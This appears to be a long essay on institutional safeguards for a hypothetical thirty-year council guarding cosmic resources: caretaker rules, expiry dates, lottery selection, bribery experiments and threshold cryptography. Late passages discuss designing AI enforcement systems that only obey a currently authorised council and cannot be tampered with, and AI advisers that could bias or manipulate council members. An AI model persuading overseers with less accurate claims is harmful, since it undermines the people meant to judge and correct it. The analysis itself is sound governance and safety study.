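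Labour won by a landslide on Saturday 14 July. On Sunday the Reserve Bank suspended foreign exchange dealing, and officials warned Muldoon that the market could not reopen without a devaluation, but he refused to devalue. Labour's leader, David Lange, heard the same advice and chose to devalue, but nobody told Muldoon. RNZ's *Crisis* (2017), based on an interview with a minister involved, explains that Lange and the officials each expected the other to do so. On Monday evening Muldoon said on television that he would not devalue as long as he was finance minister, and Lange announced a constitutional crisis. The new government could not take office until officials had certified the results, at least ten days later.

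That night Muldoon's deputy and attorney-general, Jim McLay, looked for a rule that would oblige the prime minister to give way, found none, and wrote one himself. The next morning he told Muldoon that a constitutional convention required him to follow the incoming government's wishes. McLay later called this a bluff, and the law professor Claudia Geiringer agrees that no such convention existed. Boston and colleagues think the convention was not well established in New Zealand, but they note that Malcolm Fraser, Australia's outgoing prime minister, had devalued at his successor's request in 1983.

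McLay also had a way to enforce the convention. If Muldoon refused, McLay would ask the Governor-General to dismiss Muldoon and appoint McLay, who would then do as Labour wished. They argued for a quarter of an hour before Muldoon gave in. The government devalued the dollar by 20 per cent (McDermott and Sethi, *Devaluing the dollar*). McLay's press release went into the Cabinet Manual almost unchanged.

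McLay's invented rule gave Muldoon a respectable reason to retreat, but colleagues who had turned against him and an official who could dismiss him forced him to do it. His refusal was easy to detect because he had announced it on television. The council of nine would have no official above it with the Governor-General's power of dismissal unless the treaty created one. The episode also counts against a simple rule that stewards must preserve the status quo, because Muldoon wanted to leave the exchange rate where it was, and defending that rate had already used up almost all of the country's reserves.

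### How caretakers behave the rest of the time

The longest caretaker period in New Zealand that Boston and colleagues studied lasted two months and followed the 1996 election, the first under proportional representation. Most ministers took a restrictive view of their powers, and few tried to stretch them. They had practical reasons as well as principled ones. The governing National Party was courting a smaller party, New Zealand First, and did not want to annoy it. No crisis occurred, and ministers had already made as many decisions as they could in the months before the election.

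Caretaker governments show less restraint the longer they serve. Dutch parties can take six months or more to form a government, and in the meantime caretakers introduce budgets, draft laws and make appointments, although they consult other parties about important decisions. A Swedish scholar whom Boston and colleagues cite expected caretakers in his country to act more and more like an ordinary cabinet if they had to stay for months.

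The most systematic evidence concerns how long caretakers stay. Bromo (2026), in *The Duration of Caretaker Periods and the Formation of Parliamentary Governments*, analysed 917 caretaker periods in 34 parliamentary democracies between 1945 and 2020. He counted a government as a caretaker whenever parliament had stopped supporting it or could no longer vote it out. The periods lasted 60 days on average, or 91 days when they involved an election and 14 when they did not. The longest, in Belgium in 2010 and 2011, lasted 593 days.

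Caretaker periods tended to be longer when parliament had more parties or was more polarised. They lasted about 47 per cent longer where a new government had to win a vote in parliament after its appointment. They were also about 28 per cent longer where the constitution forces a new election after repeated failures to form a government, though this estimate is less certain. Bromo suggests that such a rule adds the time needed for another election and makes the bargaining less predictable. A treaty that made the council's successor hard to install might therefore keep the old council in place for longer.

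Bromo did not measure whether caretakers kept within their limits. He avoided defining caretakers by their conduct because earlier studies had assumed that they handled only ordinary business. Evidence on whether caretakers obey their limits therefore comes mostly from individual countries, and much of it from a place where losing politicians expect to compete for office again.

### Jefferson's nineteen years and reauthorisation

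Caretaker rules limit what a government may do but don't necessarily set a date for it to leave office. After New Zealand's election of 7 November 2026, the governing parties were one seat short of a majority and stayed on as caretakers. No law sets a deadline for forming a government (Neville, 2026, *Wtf is going on and other burning post-election questions, answered*). Parliament had to meet by mid-January (*Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election*, 2026), but it could then adjourn while the parties kept negotiating.

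In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, so no generation may bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years. Enforcing one for longer would be "an act of force and not of right". He anticipated the objection that later generations can repeal laws they dislike. He answered that repeal requires a majority to overcome factions, bribery and procedural obstacles, whereas a law with an end date lapses without anyone having to act.

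Madison replied that regular expiry would bring periods without government and frighten anyone whose property depended on existing law. Some debts also pay for things that later generations enjoy. A similar objection applies to the council, because a lapse in its mandate would let whoever moved first claim the stars.

William MacAskill revives Jefferson's idea for a new reason in the Forethought essay that also proposed delaying claims in space. He thinks advanced AI could allow commitments that bind forever, so he would have major new laws and institutions expire after, say, twenty years unless they are reauthorised. He names the use of space resources as a good case for this because nobody yet has the wisdom to decide it.

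The mandate could also run in "subjective" time, ending after a certain amount of computation. If AI systems do much of society's thinking, thirty calendar years could contain far more deliberation and upheaval than thirty years do now. If the world's computation doubled every year, a mandate limited to thirty times the first year's total would run out just before the end of the fifth year. But an amount of computation is harder to check than a date. Governments may hide data centres, and better software gets more thinking out of the same number of operations. A country that wanted the council gone could also deliberately use up the allowance. The treaty could set both limits and end the mandate at whichever came first, but it would need an independent way to measure computation.

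### How Intelsat replaced its interim agreements

MacAskill cites Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, as a temporary institution that worked. Governments set it up in 1964 under interim agreements. They began negotiating definitive ones in 1969, and these came into force in 1973. MacAskill argues that the temporary terms helped bring in countries other than the United States. Those countries had reason to be wary, because an American company, Comsat, managed the system and began with about 61 per cent of the investment and the votes. The definitive agreements capped any member's vote at 40 per cent and moved management to the organisation's own staff.

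The interim agreements did not expire, though. Governments aimed to replace them by January 1970 but took three years longer, and the old terms stayed in force until then. This kept the service running but also prolonged Comsat's control. The United States eventually gave up some of its power, partly because a global network needed other countries' traffic and ground stations. A council that could guard the stars without anyone's help would have less reason to share power.

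If the council's mandate lapses on a fixed date, governments that fear leaving the resources without a steward will feel pressure to renew it on almost any terms. If it continues until a successor is ready, the council benefits from delay. A treaty could combine the two designs by naming a reserve council at the start, which would take over on the last day of the thirtieth year unless governments had agreed on something else.

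### Caretaker rules for the council

Under caretaker rules, the council would treat any licence to leave the Solar System as a major decision and defer it. If the decision could not wait, the council would choose a temporary measure, such as licensing a scientific probe that stays within range of recall. If no temporary measure would do, it would need the support of a majority of the signatory states. This is New Zealand's test, which suits a council better than Australia's because a duty only to consult would let nine people proceed against everyone's advice. The council would fill vacancies only until the end of its mandate, and it would give its successor the right to cancel its contracts for tracking or interceptors. Once governments had chosen that successor, the council would follow the successor's advice on anything urgent.

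The New Zealand manual gives the prime minister the final say on how the caretaker convention applies, even though the convention restrains the prime minister. The council should not have the final say on its own limits. New Zealand's Parliament also has an opposition that wants the caretaker's job and watches for mistakes. A council without such rivals would need someone paid under the treaty to raise objections.

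A council member who owns shares in a launch company could use caretaker rules to stall a competitor's application, calling the delay prudent because the rules require deferral. The treaty could address this by requiring the council to publish every deferral with its reasons. The rules also do little about decisions made just before a caretaker period begins, such as those New Zealand's ministers made in 1996. Companies that expected the treaty would hurry to launch, so it would have to cover missions already under construction.

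### When waiting is also irreversible

The mandate to preserve depends on telling reversible acts from irreversible ones. Every act is irreversible in the strictest physical sense, since a rocket cannot unburn its fuel, so it is more useful to call an act irreversible if it removes options that later decision-makers would otherwise have had. By that definition, waiting is also irreversible, because it removes options too.

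The universe's expansion is accelerating, so a probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of delay brings that limit about one light year closer and so shrinks the reachable volume by roughly one part in 5.5 billion. Over the council's thirty years, the volume would shrink by about one part in 180 million, a loss of around a hundred galaxies if about twenty billion are within reach today.

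Someone who thinks every star should hold as many people as possible will find that loss enormous, but it is a tiny share of what remains, and the council would know its size in advance. A mistaken launch could decide the fate of a far larger share. The treaty could therefore define an act as irreversible if it puts more than a stated fraction of reachable resources beyond later people's control, or settles who holds that fraction, and later people could not undo it within a stated time. The treaty would have to count launches together, because a thousand small missions could each stay under the threshold but exceed it in total.

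A rival that may launch first poses a harder problem. If the council waits and the rival succeeds, later generations could lose most of what the council was guarding. New Zealand's ministers faced a similar problem on a smaller scale in 1996. A regional health authority was about to give a heart surgery contract to a group that included a private firm, and the New Zealand First party opposed private provision. The health minister, Jenny Shipley, told the authority to wait. Letting the contract go ahead might have bound the next government, but by stopping it she reversed a policy that had been in place before the election.

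At a seminar the following year, some officials and academics argued that a caretaker should not change existing policy without the new parliament's approval. Most preferred to ask whether the matter was significant, whether parliament would probably support the action and whether the action was easy to reverse. Boston and colleagues thought the stricter view too restrictive, especially when a caretaker stays in office for a long time. Their reasoning also suits the council, whose job is to protect its successors' freedom to choose, even if that sometimes means changing the status quo.

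On that reading, the council may stop a rival's probe near Earth. The owners of an uncrewed probe can build another, though at great expense, but nobody may ever be able to take back the star system it was heading for. The argument fails if the probe carries people, since their deaths would be as irreversible as anything the council was trying to prevent. A treaty that allowed interception would therefore have to ban crewed missions separately and enforce that ban on the ground.

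### The emergency exception

The council would almost certainly present its plan to send its own probes "to protect" the resources as an emergency measure. Caretaker rules allow for emergencies, and New Zealand's manual lets the amount of consultation vary with how urgent and confidential the matter is. A rumour about a secret foreign programme would be both, and the council would be the main source of information about it. A steward that could declare an emergency would have little need to break the rules to escape its mandate. Emergency measures also tend to outlast their causes. The decree that suspended civil liberties in Germany after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 stayed in force until 1945.

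Defenders of the mandate can reply that the treaty should list in advance the measures that need no court hearing, and include only those a successor could undo. The list might let the council increase its tracking, publish its evidence, demand an inspection and intercept uncrewed craft within a set distance of the Sun. Each measure would end after thirty days unless a majority of signatories renewed it. The list would never include sending the council's own probes to other stars, however alarming the rumour. The council should also have some warning. Forethought expects industrial expansion to be visible and slow compared with progress in software, at least at first, and a programme able to settle other stars would probably need large factories and launch sites.

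The list would still have gaps. The council might use an emergency to build hundreds of new interceptors. A successor could dismantle them only if the council handed them over, so a technically reversible measure may not be reversible politically. A rival might also find a method that the drafters had not imagined, and a council that kept to the list would then lose the race. Supporters of strict limits have to accept that risk. They can argue that it is smaller than the risk of letting the council decide when the limits apply, but the comparison depends on how likely a secret launch is, and nobody has a good estimate. The list also leaves the council with enough force to stop everyone else, which any effective moratorium requires but which makes the council harder to restrain.

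### Expiry dates and AI systems

McLay's threat worked because the Treasury and the Reserve Bank would have taken their orders from him the same day if the Governor-General had dismissed Muldoon. Similarly, an expiry date works only if the clerks who license launches and the crews who operate the interceptors stop obeying the old council and start obeying the new one when the thirty years are up. If AI systems do that work, engineers must design them beforehand to make that switch.

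They could design the systems to accept the council's orders only with a current authorisation, which the signatories would issue once a year. The council's power would then end if nobody did anything, which applies Jefferson's point about repeal to the machinery. But the council might order its engineers to remove the check, alter the clock or train another system without it. The check would work only if people outside the council controlled the software and the computers that run it. Simply shutting the interceptors down when an authorisation expired would leave the stars unguarded, so the systems would also need to identify the right successor, possibly while two bodies claimed the title.

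Engineers might try to prevent tampering by making the systems impossible to change. Those systems would then enforce every other provision of the mandate too, including its mistakes, and the signatories could not extend the council's term by even a month if they all agreed that its successor was not ready. MacAskill's expiry dates are meant to prevent this kind of permanent commitment. If the signatories keep the ability to change the systems, somebody has to hold the access codes, and a council that obtained them could remove its own end date.

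## Choosing stewards by lot and replacing them often

A council that serves for thirty years gives every firm and government with an interest in cosmic resources thirty years to win over its members, and a good reason to place its own people on the council at the start. Choosing members by lottery and replacing them soon afterwards would make both much harder. Political theorists call selection by lottery sortition and the regular replacement of office-holders rotation. Presidential term limits use rotation without sortition.

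Bagg argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that a lottery is harder to corrupt than an appointment or an election for three reasons. People who want a friendly official can lobby the minister who appoints one or pay for a candidate's campaign, but they can't lobby a random draw. Career officials may also hope for a later job in the industry they regulate, while a bus driver chosen to serve for a few weeks has no such career to protect. Finally, officials tend to come from the same circles and share the same blind spots, more so than randomly chosen citizens. A firm could still bribe or threaten those citizens, but Bagg thinks bribes and threats are easier to police than hints about future jobs.

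Bagg takes the underlying principle from the political theorist Peter Stone, who argues that any procedure that lets good reasons influence a choice also lets in bad ones, while a lottery shuts out both. A lottery therefore ignores honesty and experience as well as ambition. Bagg is writing about regulators and public contracts, but this trade-off may suit stewards of cosmic resources even better, because many of the engineers, space lawyers and diplomats best qualified to judge a launch will have worked for a likely applicant.

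### Drawing the names

The pool for a council that acts for humanity would ideally contain every adult alive, but nobody keeps such a list. The treaty could instead have the organisers draw countries, weighted by population, and then draw a person from each chosen country's register. India and China would together hold about three of the nine seats in an average year. A country the size of New Zealand would have roughly one chance in six of filling even one seat in thirty years of annual draws. Small states would probably demand a different weighting, and the bargaining over it would bring back some of the politics that the lottery is meant to keep out.

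Most people who receive an invitation decline it. When Climate Assembly UK, which advised Parliament on cutting emissions, sent out 30,000 letters in 2019, about 1,750 people volunteered for 110 places. Volunteers differ from people who refuse, so organisers usually stratify the final draw, sorting volunteers by traits such as sex, age, education and region and filling a quota for each. This corrects only for the traits they measure. It would not detect a volunteer who had said yes because a launch company had promised them a reward. Owen and Smith (2018), in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, prefer compulsory service, with exemptions like those for jury duty.

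A draw can go wrong by accident. In 1969 the United States drew capsules containing birth dates to decide which young men to call up for Vietnam, but officials had mixed the capsules badly, and men born late in the year were more likely to get an early call-up. To guard against both accidents and cheating, organisers can publish a numbered list of candidates and a formula that will pick names using future numbers nobody controls, such as next week's national lottery results. Anyone can then repeat the calculation to confirm that the draw was fair, though this does not prove that the right names were on the list. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, chooses the ten voting members of its nominating committee in roughly this way, with no more than two from the same employer.

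### Athens

Ancient Athens ran the largest experiment with government by lot, and Owen and Smith describe the institutions the Athenians built around it. In 507 BCE, Cleisthenes divided the citizens into ten new tribes that cut across the aristocratic families' networks of kin and clients. Each tribe supplied fifty members, chosen by annual lottery, to the Council of Five Hundred, which prepared the work of the citizens' assembly and supervised the administration. Each group of fifty led the Council for a tenth of the year, with a chairman chosen by lot every day. No one could serve on the Council more than twice, and roughly a third of all citizens are thought to have served.

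The courts rotated even faster. Athens drew 6,000 jurors a year and split them by lot into panels of 501 to 1,501, and another lottery assigned the panels to courtrooms. Each court sat for a single day. A litigant who wanted to bribe jurors would not have known whom to approach until it was too late.

The Athenians elected their generals rather than choosing them by lot, since they thought war needed skill, and Pericles won that office about fifteen years in a row. Officials also had to account for their conduct when they left office, and Bagg notes that randomly selected citizens carried out some of these audits. Only citizens, a minority of the city's adults, could take part in the lottery.

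It offered little protection against force. In 411 BCE a group of oligarchs walked into the Council's chamber with hidden daggers and about 120 armed young men. They told the members to collect their pay for the rest of the year and leave, and according to the historian Thucydides the members left without protest. People who never planned to hold power may be unprepared to defend it, which matters for the council of nine because it would be guarding interceptors.

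### Venice and Florence

From 1268 until Napoleon ended the republic in 1797, Venice combined lots with votes to choose its head of state, the doge. A lottery picked thirty members of the Great Council, and a second lottery cut them to nine. These nine elected forty people, each of whom needed at least seven votes. A lottery cut the forty to twelve, who elected twenty-five with at least nine votes each. Another lottery cut the twenty-five to nine, who elected forty-five with at least seven votes each. A last lottery cut the forty-five to eleven, who elected forty-one with at least nine votes each. The forty-one chose the doge, who needed twenty-five of their votes.

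The lotteries made it hard to know whom to bribe, and the large majorities stopped a faction from exploiting a lucky draw. A faction with a fifth of the Great Council would have filled at least seven of nine seats about once in 3,200 draws. The system kept rival factions from buying the office, but it did not guarantee the character of the winner, who then served for life. Marino Faliero, elected in 1354, plotted within a year to make himself the city's prince. Venice relied on other bodies to restrain the doge, and the Council of Ten learned of the plot and had Faliero beheaded.

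Florence also used rotation. From 1328 it chose the members of its chief executive body, the Signoria, by drawing names from bags. Like the council in this example, the Signoria had nine members, but they served for only two months. Every few years, a committee voted in secret on all the candidates, and officials called *accoppiatori* put the names of those who passed into the bags. Anyone who owed taxes, or whose close relative had just served, had to stand aside.

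In 1433 a hostile Signoria exiled Cosimo de' Medici, head of the city's richest banking family, but a year later this lottery happened to produce one that called him back. His supporters kept the lottery but put their own *accoppiatori* in charge of filling the bags with names, and used emergency commissions to extend these officials' powers. The officials put in so few names that they could largely predict who would be drawn. In 1455 critics restored genuine draws. Three years later the Medici party summoned the citizens to the main square, surrounded them with armed men and had them approve a commission that brought back the old control.

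Cosimo held the top post for only a few months in total, yet his family dominated Florence for sixty years, through some 360 Signorie. The Medici kept power despite this rotation because they controlled the pool of eligible names. A treaty on the stars would face the same danger in its eligibility rules. Excluding shareholders in launch companies and people whom a security agency considers a risk may be sensible, but a government that ran the security checks could control the council's pool as the *accoppiatori* controlled Florence's. Governments with opposing interests would therefore need to inspect the list before each draw, and every exclusion would need a published reason.

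### What randomly chosen people can decide well

Modern proposals often ask citizens chosen by lot to write laws. John Gastil and Erik Olin Wright suggested replacing one chamber of an elected legislature with a chamber chosen this way, whose members would serve for five years, or for two with an option to renew. Owen and Smith object that every earlier body with serious power that used lots also rotated its members quickly. Long-serving members would become known, and lobbyists would target those with important committee posts. Members would also lack the protection of a political party, which at its best watches its legislators and limits the favors any one of them can sell.

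Owen and Smith also think that a single body chosen by lot should not both set the agenda and judge what is on it. In Athens, the open assembly took most of the initiative, while bodies chosen by lot prepared, checked and carried out decisions. Members who choose the agenda have reasons to form alliances, and those whose favourite subject loses may stop caring about the rest. Owen and Smith would instead keep a pool of 6,000 people, renewed every year or two, and draw groups of 150 to 300 from it as questions came up. A further lottery would assign the questions to groups. Even complicated constitutional subjects have needed no more than about twenty-five days of meetings.

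Bagg would give citizens chosen by lot a narrower job than legislating. He thinks most people can handle hard political questions, but that laws can't be judged in isolation, because each competes with others for money and attention. Learning enough to judge them independently might take years, by which time members would have become something like career politicians. If they served for less time, they would depend on whoever prepared their briefings. He therefore proposes citizen oversight juries that would sit for a few days or weeks to decide a yes-or-no question, such as whether a regulator had favoured a company at the public's expense. Opposing advocates would supply the evidence, as in a trial, so the jurors would not have to trust a supposedly neutral official.

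This suits the case of the council member who holds shares in a launch company. A jury could decide whether a licence had favoured that firm without deciding what should happen to the galaxy. Rival applicants would bring some cases, and the treaty could also send every approved launch to a jury automatically. Bagg's biggest worry about his own proposal is that another body with a veto would entrench the status quo and block reform. That is closer to an advantage here, because the council's job is to keep things as they are for thirty years.

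Juries could also supervise the nine directly. *Constituency Juries* (2025) proposes that about fifty randomly chosen constituents question their member of parliament every month, with the power to censure the member or trigger a recall election. Service would be compulsory, for overlapping three-month terms. A parliament of 500 would need 25,000 jurors at a time, which is expensive, but a lobbyist would have to corrupt a great many of them to have much effect. A jury for each steward could have similar powers. Governments might then appoint experts to the council, with jurors chosen by lot to supervise them.

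The difficult case is the council's plan to send its own probes "to protect" the resources. A jury could decide whether the mandate allows such a launch, but could not easily decide whether a foreign government is secretly building probes. Jurors could probably handle complicated evidence, since Bagg cites research suggesting that they cope with experts better than critics claim. But this evidence would come from intelligence agencies that might refuse to show it to jurors, and the accused government would have no advocate unless the treaty provided one.

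### Paying the members later

Voters cannot use elections to punish stewards who are chosen by lot and serve only once. John's *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* suggests delaying part of their pay instead. It proposes a futures assembly of 100 to 600 citizens, chosen by lot for a single term of three to five years, to promote the welfare of future generations. About thirty years later, another assembly would judge how well they had done and set their pension bonuses accordingly.

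A single audit would encourage members to look only thirty years ahead. John's version therefore repeats the audit, so the auditors' bonuses depend on whether the next assembly thinks they judged fairly. An assembly in 2030 would want to please the assembly of 2060, which would want to please the one in 2090. He discusses a version with a known final auditor, which works only if each generation is confident that this last body will judge honestly without being paid to. In a version with no known end, every assembly can expect a successor to reward it.

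The economist Charlotte Siegmann derives a condition for the open-ended version to work. Let γ be the satisfaction an auditor gets from giving one dollar to the previous assembly, measured in the auditor's own dollars. Let δ be the fraction by which the auditor discounts a reward due in thirty years, to allow for impatience, death and the chance that a government abolishes the scheme. The scheme works only if γ < 1 − δ. Otherwise, the bonus for honest auditing would have to grow with each generation. For example, an auditor who values a dollar due in thirty years at 40 cents must get less than 40 cents' worth of satisfaction from giving a dollar to the previous assembly.

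Even if this condition holds, a bad outcome is mathematically possible as well as a good one. Each assembly could pay its predecessor regardless of what it had done, expecting the same favour in return. John thinks this is unlikely, because the official mandate would give members an obvious standard to follow and a government could abolish an openly corrupt assembly. He also says that nobody has tried anything like the scheme. He thinks it might lengthen political horizons to a hundred or a thousand years, but very probably not to a million.

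Deferred pay for stewards of cosmic resources raises two complications that John does not discuss. Thirty years after a probe leaves, auditors could see whether the council had broken its mandate, but not whether the settlement had turned out well. A bonus also has little effect on a member who has been offered a share of a star system, or on a council that expects to control its auditors. Deferred pay probably works best against carelessness and small favours, when the auditors are secure and the temptation is modest.

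### Rotation and bribery in the laboratory

Bribery often depends on a relationship. A firm that pays an official needs to believe that she will return the favour, and she is more likely to do so if she expects more payments. After Germany's federal government decided in 1998 to rotate staff in sensitive posts, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink 2004) tested whether breaking up these relationships reduces corruption. The working version, *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999), gives the design and figures.

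Most participants were students at the University of Bonn. Half played firms and half played officials, and the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each of thirty rounds, a firm could offer its official up to 9 talers, the laboratory's currency. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers, and an official who accepted received three times the amount offered. The official then chose between an honest option, which paid 36 talers to each of them, and a harmful one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 and took 3 talers from each of the sixteen other people in the session. Even after taking a bribe, an official therefore earned 6 talers less by choosing the harmful option. Every accepted bribe also carried a 0.3 per cent chance that both players would lose all their earnings and leave the game.

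In an earlier experiment by Abbink and two colleagues, the same firm and official stayed together for all thirty rounds. In the new one, a random draw paired them afresh each round. The average offer was 1.65 talers, down from 2.93, and officials who received an offer were less likely to return the favour. Officials chose the harmful option in 14.3 per cent of rounds, down from 43.3 per cent.

Later experiments broadly agree that rotation makes officials less likely to favour bribers, but disagree about whether it deters people from offering bribes. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that bribed officials in both countries reciprocated less often when they dealt with strangers. German firms bribed less as a result, but the change among Chinese firms was not statistically significant. *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the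 whistle* (2020) studied officials who had committed to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change the proportion of firms offering bribes, though officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

Outside the laboratory, customs services move officers between offices for the same reason, as U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* describes. Abbink says field evidence is hard to collect because corruption is secret and governments usually introduce rotation just after a scandal, when everybody is being careful anyway. He adds that rotation costs money and loses expertise, and that bribery can be common even without a continuing relationship. Cities have bribed Olympic officials to win a single decision on where to hold the Games. A licence to launch to another star resembles an Olympic bid more than a customs inspection, since the buyer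 may need to win only once.

### The arithmetic of capture

Suppose that one fifth of the people in the pool would sell their votes, all to the same buyer, and that a lottery fills the nine seats on a council. The buyer needs five votes for a majority. The chance of drawing exactly five sellers is 126 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.65 per cent. The chance of drawing six or more is about 0.31 per cent, so the buyer has about a 2 per cent chance of controlling the council.

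Now suppose the treaty replaces all nine members every year. The chance that at least one of the thirty councils is captured is 1 − 0.9804³⁰, or about 45 per cent. The chance that two councils in a row are captured is only about 1 per cent, because there are twenty-nine consecutive pairs and the chance that both councils in a given pair are captured is about 0.02 × 0.02.

If the same nine people stayed for thirty years, the buyer would have only one draw, with a 2 per cent chance of success. But members can also change sides while in office. If each honest member had a 3 per cent chance every year of going over to the buyer, the buyer would have about an 87 per cent chance of holding a majority by the end of the thirtieth year. With a one-year council, the same yearly risk would raise the buyer's chance only from about 2 to about 3 per cent by the end of the term.

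Rotation therefore protects well against slow entrenchment but makes a single irreversible act more likely. A captured council that delays a competitor's application does limited damage before its successor takes over, but it could launch probes in an afternoon, and a patient buyer could wait for a favourable draw. The risk of members overstaying is somewhere in between, since members chosen by lot who have served for a few months would probably have few allies to help them stay.

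Requiring successive councils to agree can reduce this risk. John suggests something similar for changes to his assembly's own rules, which would need large majorities in two successive assemblies and take effect only under a third. If two yearly councils in a row had to approve a launch, the buyer's chance over the thirty years would drop from 45 to about 1 per cent, but the decision could take a year or more. Monthly councils would be quicker, but they would give the buyer 360 draws, and the chance of two captured councils in a row would rise to about 13 per cent. Requiring three monthly councils in a row to approve would cut the chance to about 0.3 per cent, with a delay of two or three months. Faced with the supposed secret foreign programme, governments might not be willing to wait that long.

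A larger council also helps, as long as most of the pool is honest. A higher threshold for consent would help as well, at the price of more deadlock. With one fifth of the pool for sale and a simple majority deciding, the figures are:

| Seats | Chance that one draw gives a captured majority | Chance of at least one in thirty yearly draws |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2% | 45% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 12% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 1.1% |
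| 51 | 0.00008% | 0.002% |

These gains depend on who is in the pool. If the buyer controlled 60 per cent of it, as the Medici might have done, the buyer would hold a majority on a council of nine 73 per cent of the time and on a council of fifty-one 93 per cent of the time. A bigger council also doesn't stop a single member from doing a quiet favour. If a fifth of the pool would sell favours, nine random members include at least one seller about 87 per cent of the time, and fifty-one members almost always do.

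The calculation also assumes that members sell their votes independently. In the experiment reported in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015), both bribers and officials behaved more corruptly when deciding in groups than when deciding alone. If corrupt members can persuade their colleagues, the real risk is higher than the table suggests. But the buyer has to find members willing to sell, and the treaty could make that harder by keeping members' names secret while they serve, as some courts do for jurors.

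### Amateurs and their advisers

Somebody has to explain the tracking data to nine newcomers every year. John's assembly would have archivists, outside experts and a research staff that might outnumber its members. He would set aside about the first year of each term for learning, which would take up all of a one-year term. *Constituency Juries* acknowledges that short terms make it harder for lobbyists to reach members but may leave members dependent on civil servants. The council's permanent staff could stay for the full thirty years, writing every briefing and deciding which rumours were worth mentioning. If one company or government captured the head of that staff, the outcome of the lottery would matter much less.

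An AI adviser would make this problem worse. If the same system briefed all thirty councils, one hidden bias could sway them all in the same direction, and the arithmetic would no longer hold because it requires independent draws. Owen and Smith suggest also choosing the people who run assemblies by lot, to make them harder to capture. That works because people differ, whereas copies of one model would give much the same advice whichever copy was drawn.

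Experiments in 2025 showed that AI systems could change people's minds in conversation. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate political and social questions online against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and party, it was more persuasive in 64 per cent of the cases where one side did better. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested nineteen models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

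Both experiments used models that newer ones have since overtaken. Neither tested officeholders, who might be more suspicious, or might find a model harder to ignore if it were their only source able to interpret the data. Participants also talked to a model for only minutes, while a council member might rely on one every working day for a year and reveal far more than their age and party.

AI could also make amateurs more independent. A newcomer who can question an AI expert at any hour has less need of a staff with its own interests, and might learn in a month what John expects to take a year. But this depends on who controls the AI. Bagg's method of having openly partisan advocates supply the information could be adapted so that governments with opposing views on settlement each provide an AI adviser, and members could put the same question to all of them. If only one company or country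 had access to the most capable systems, its adviser would probably argue better than the others even when it was wrong, and members who had served only a few months would have trouble noticing.

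## Shared keys: making stewards unable to act alone

A lottery changes who sits on the council, but whoever sits there can still order a launch. Trustees' duties and caretaker limits don't prevent this either, because a council could break them and face the consequences later, if at all. Engineers could instead build the council's probes and interceptors to respond to an order only after at least k of n separate key-holders have approved it. This is called multi-key custody.

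The main advantage of shared keys is that key-holders judge a launch before it happens. Shared keys also depend less on each member's character. A member who would break an oath for a share of a star system still can't launch alone, and a blackmailer gains little by coercing an honest member whose key isn't enough by itself.

But keys can only prevent acts. They cannot make a council stop a rival's probe or hand over to its successor.

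### Splitting a secret

The simplest version of shared keys uses padlocks. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them, but no five, can open. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. A council of nine that also required six members to open the cabinet would need 126 padlocks and 56 keys each.

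The cryptographer Adi Shamir devised a way to share a secret using arithmetic instead of padlocks. Two points determine a straight line, three a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. To share a secret number among n people so that any k can recover it, a dealer picks a random polynomial of degree k − 1 that equals the secret at x = 0, then gives each person its value at a different nonzero x as their share.

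Suppose the secret is 5 and any three holders should be able to recover it. The dealer picks the random coefficients 3 and 2, which gives q(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x². All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. (The modulus must be a prime larger than both the secret and the number of holders.) The first three shares are:

- q(1) = 10
- q(2) = 19, which leaves 2
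- q(3) = 32, which leaves 15

The dealer can continue to x = 4 and beyond for more holders, and then destroys the polynomial.

To recover the secret, three holders multiply their shares by weights and add the results. The weights depend only on the holders' positions. For position 1, with the others at 2 and 3, the weight is (0 − 2)(0 − 3) / ((1 − 2)(1 − 3)) = 6/2 = 3. The same formula gives −3 for position 2 and 1 for position 3. The sum is 3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 1 × 15 = 39, and the remainder after dividing by 17 is the secret, 5.

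Two holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the secret. With shares 10 and 2, they can work out that the secret is 24 plus the third share, modulo 17. But the third share could equally well be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret could be too. A faster computer would not help them, because they would still not have the third share.

Shamir also shows how to give some people more power by giving them more shares. In a company where signing a cheque takes three shares, the president might hold three and each vice-president two. Great powers would probably ask for something similar in a stewardship treaty, and if using the key took six shares, a government that held six could act alone.

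### Signing without assembling the key

In the scheme so far, the dealer has the whole secret, and so does any device that reassembles it. Shamir's cheque-signing machine rebuilds the company's key for each signature and then destroys it. Someone who tampered with such a machine just once could copy the key and keep it permanently.

Threshold signatures avoid this. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check. In a threshold scheme, each holder uses a share of the key to compute part of the signature, and the parts combine into the full signature. As a toy example, suppose that signing a message means multiplying it by the key and taking the remainder after division by 17. The correct signature for message 4 is 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves 3. The three holders separately compute 4 × 10, 4 × 2 and 4 × 15, which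 leave 6, 8 and 9. Combining these with the same weights as before gives 18 − 24 + 9 = 3, the correct signature, without anyone reconstructing the key.

This toy scheme would be useless in practice because anyone who saw the message 4 and the signature 3 could work out the key. Real schemes use operations that are very hard to reverse. The holders can also generate their shares jointly, without a dealer, so that the full key never exists in one place.

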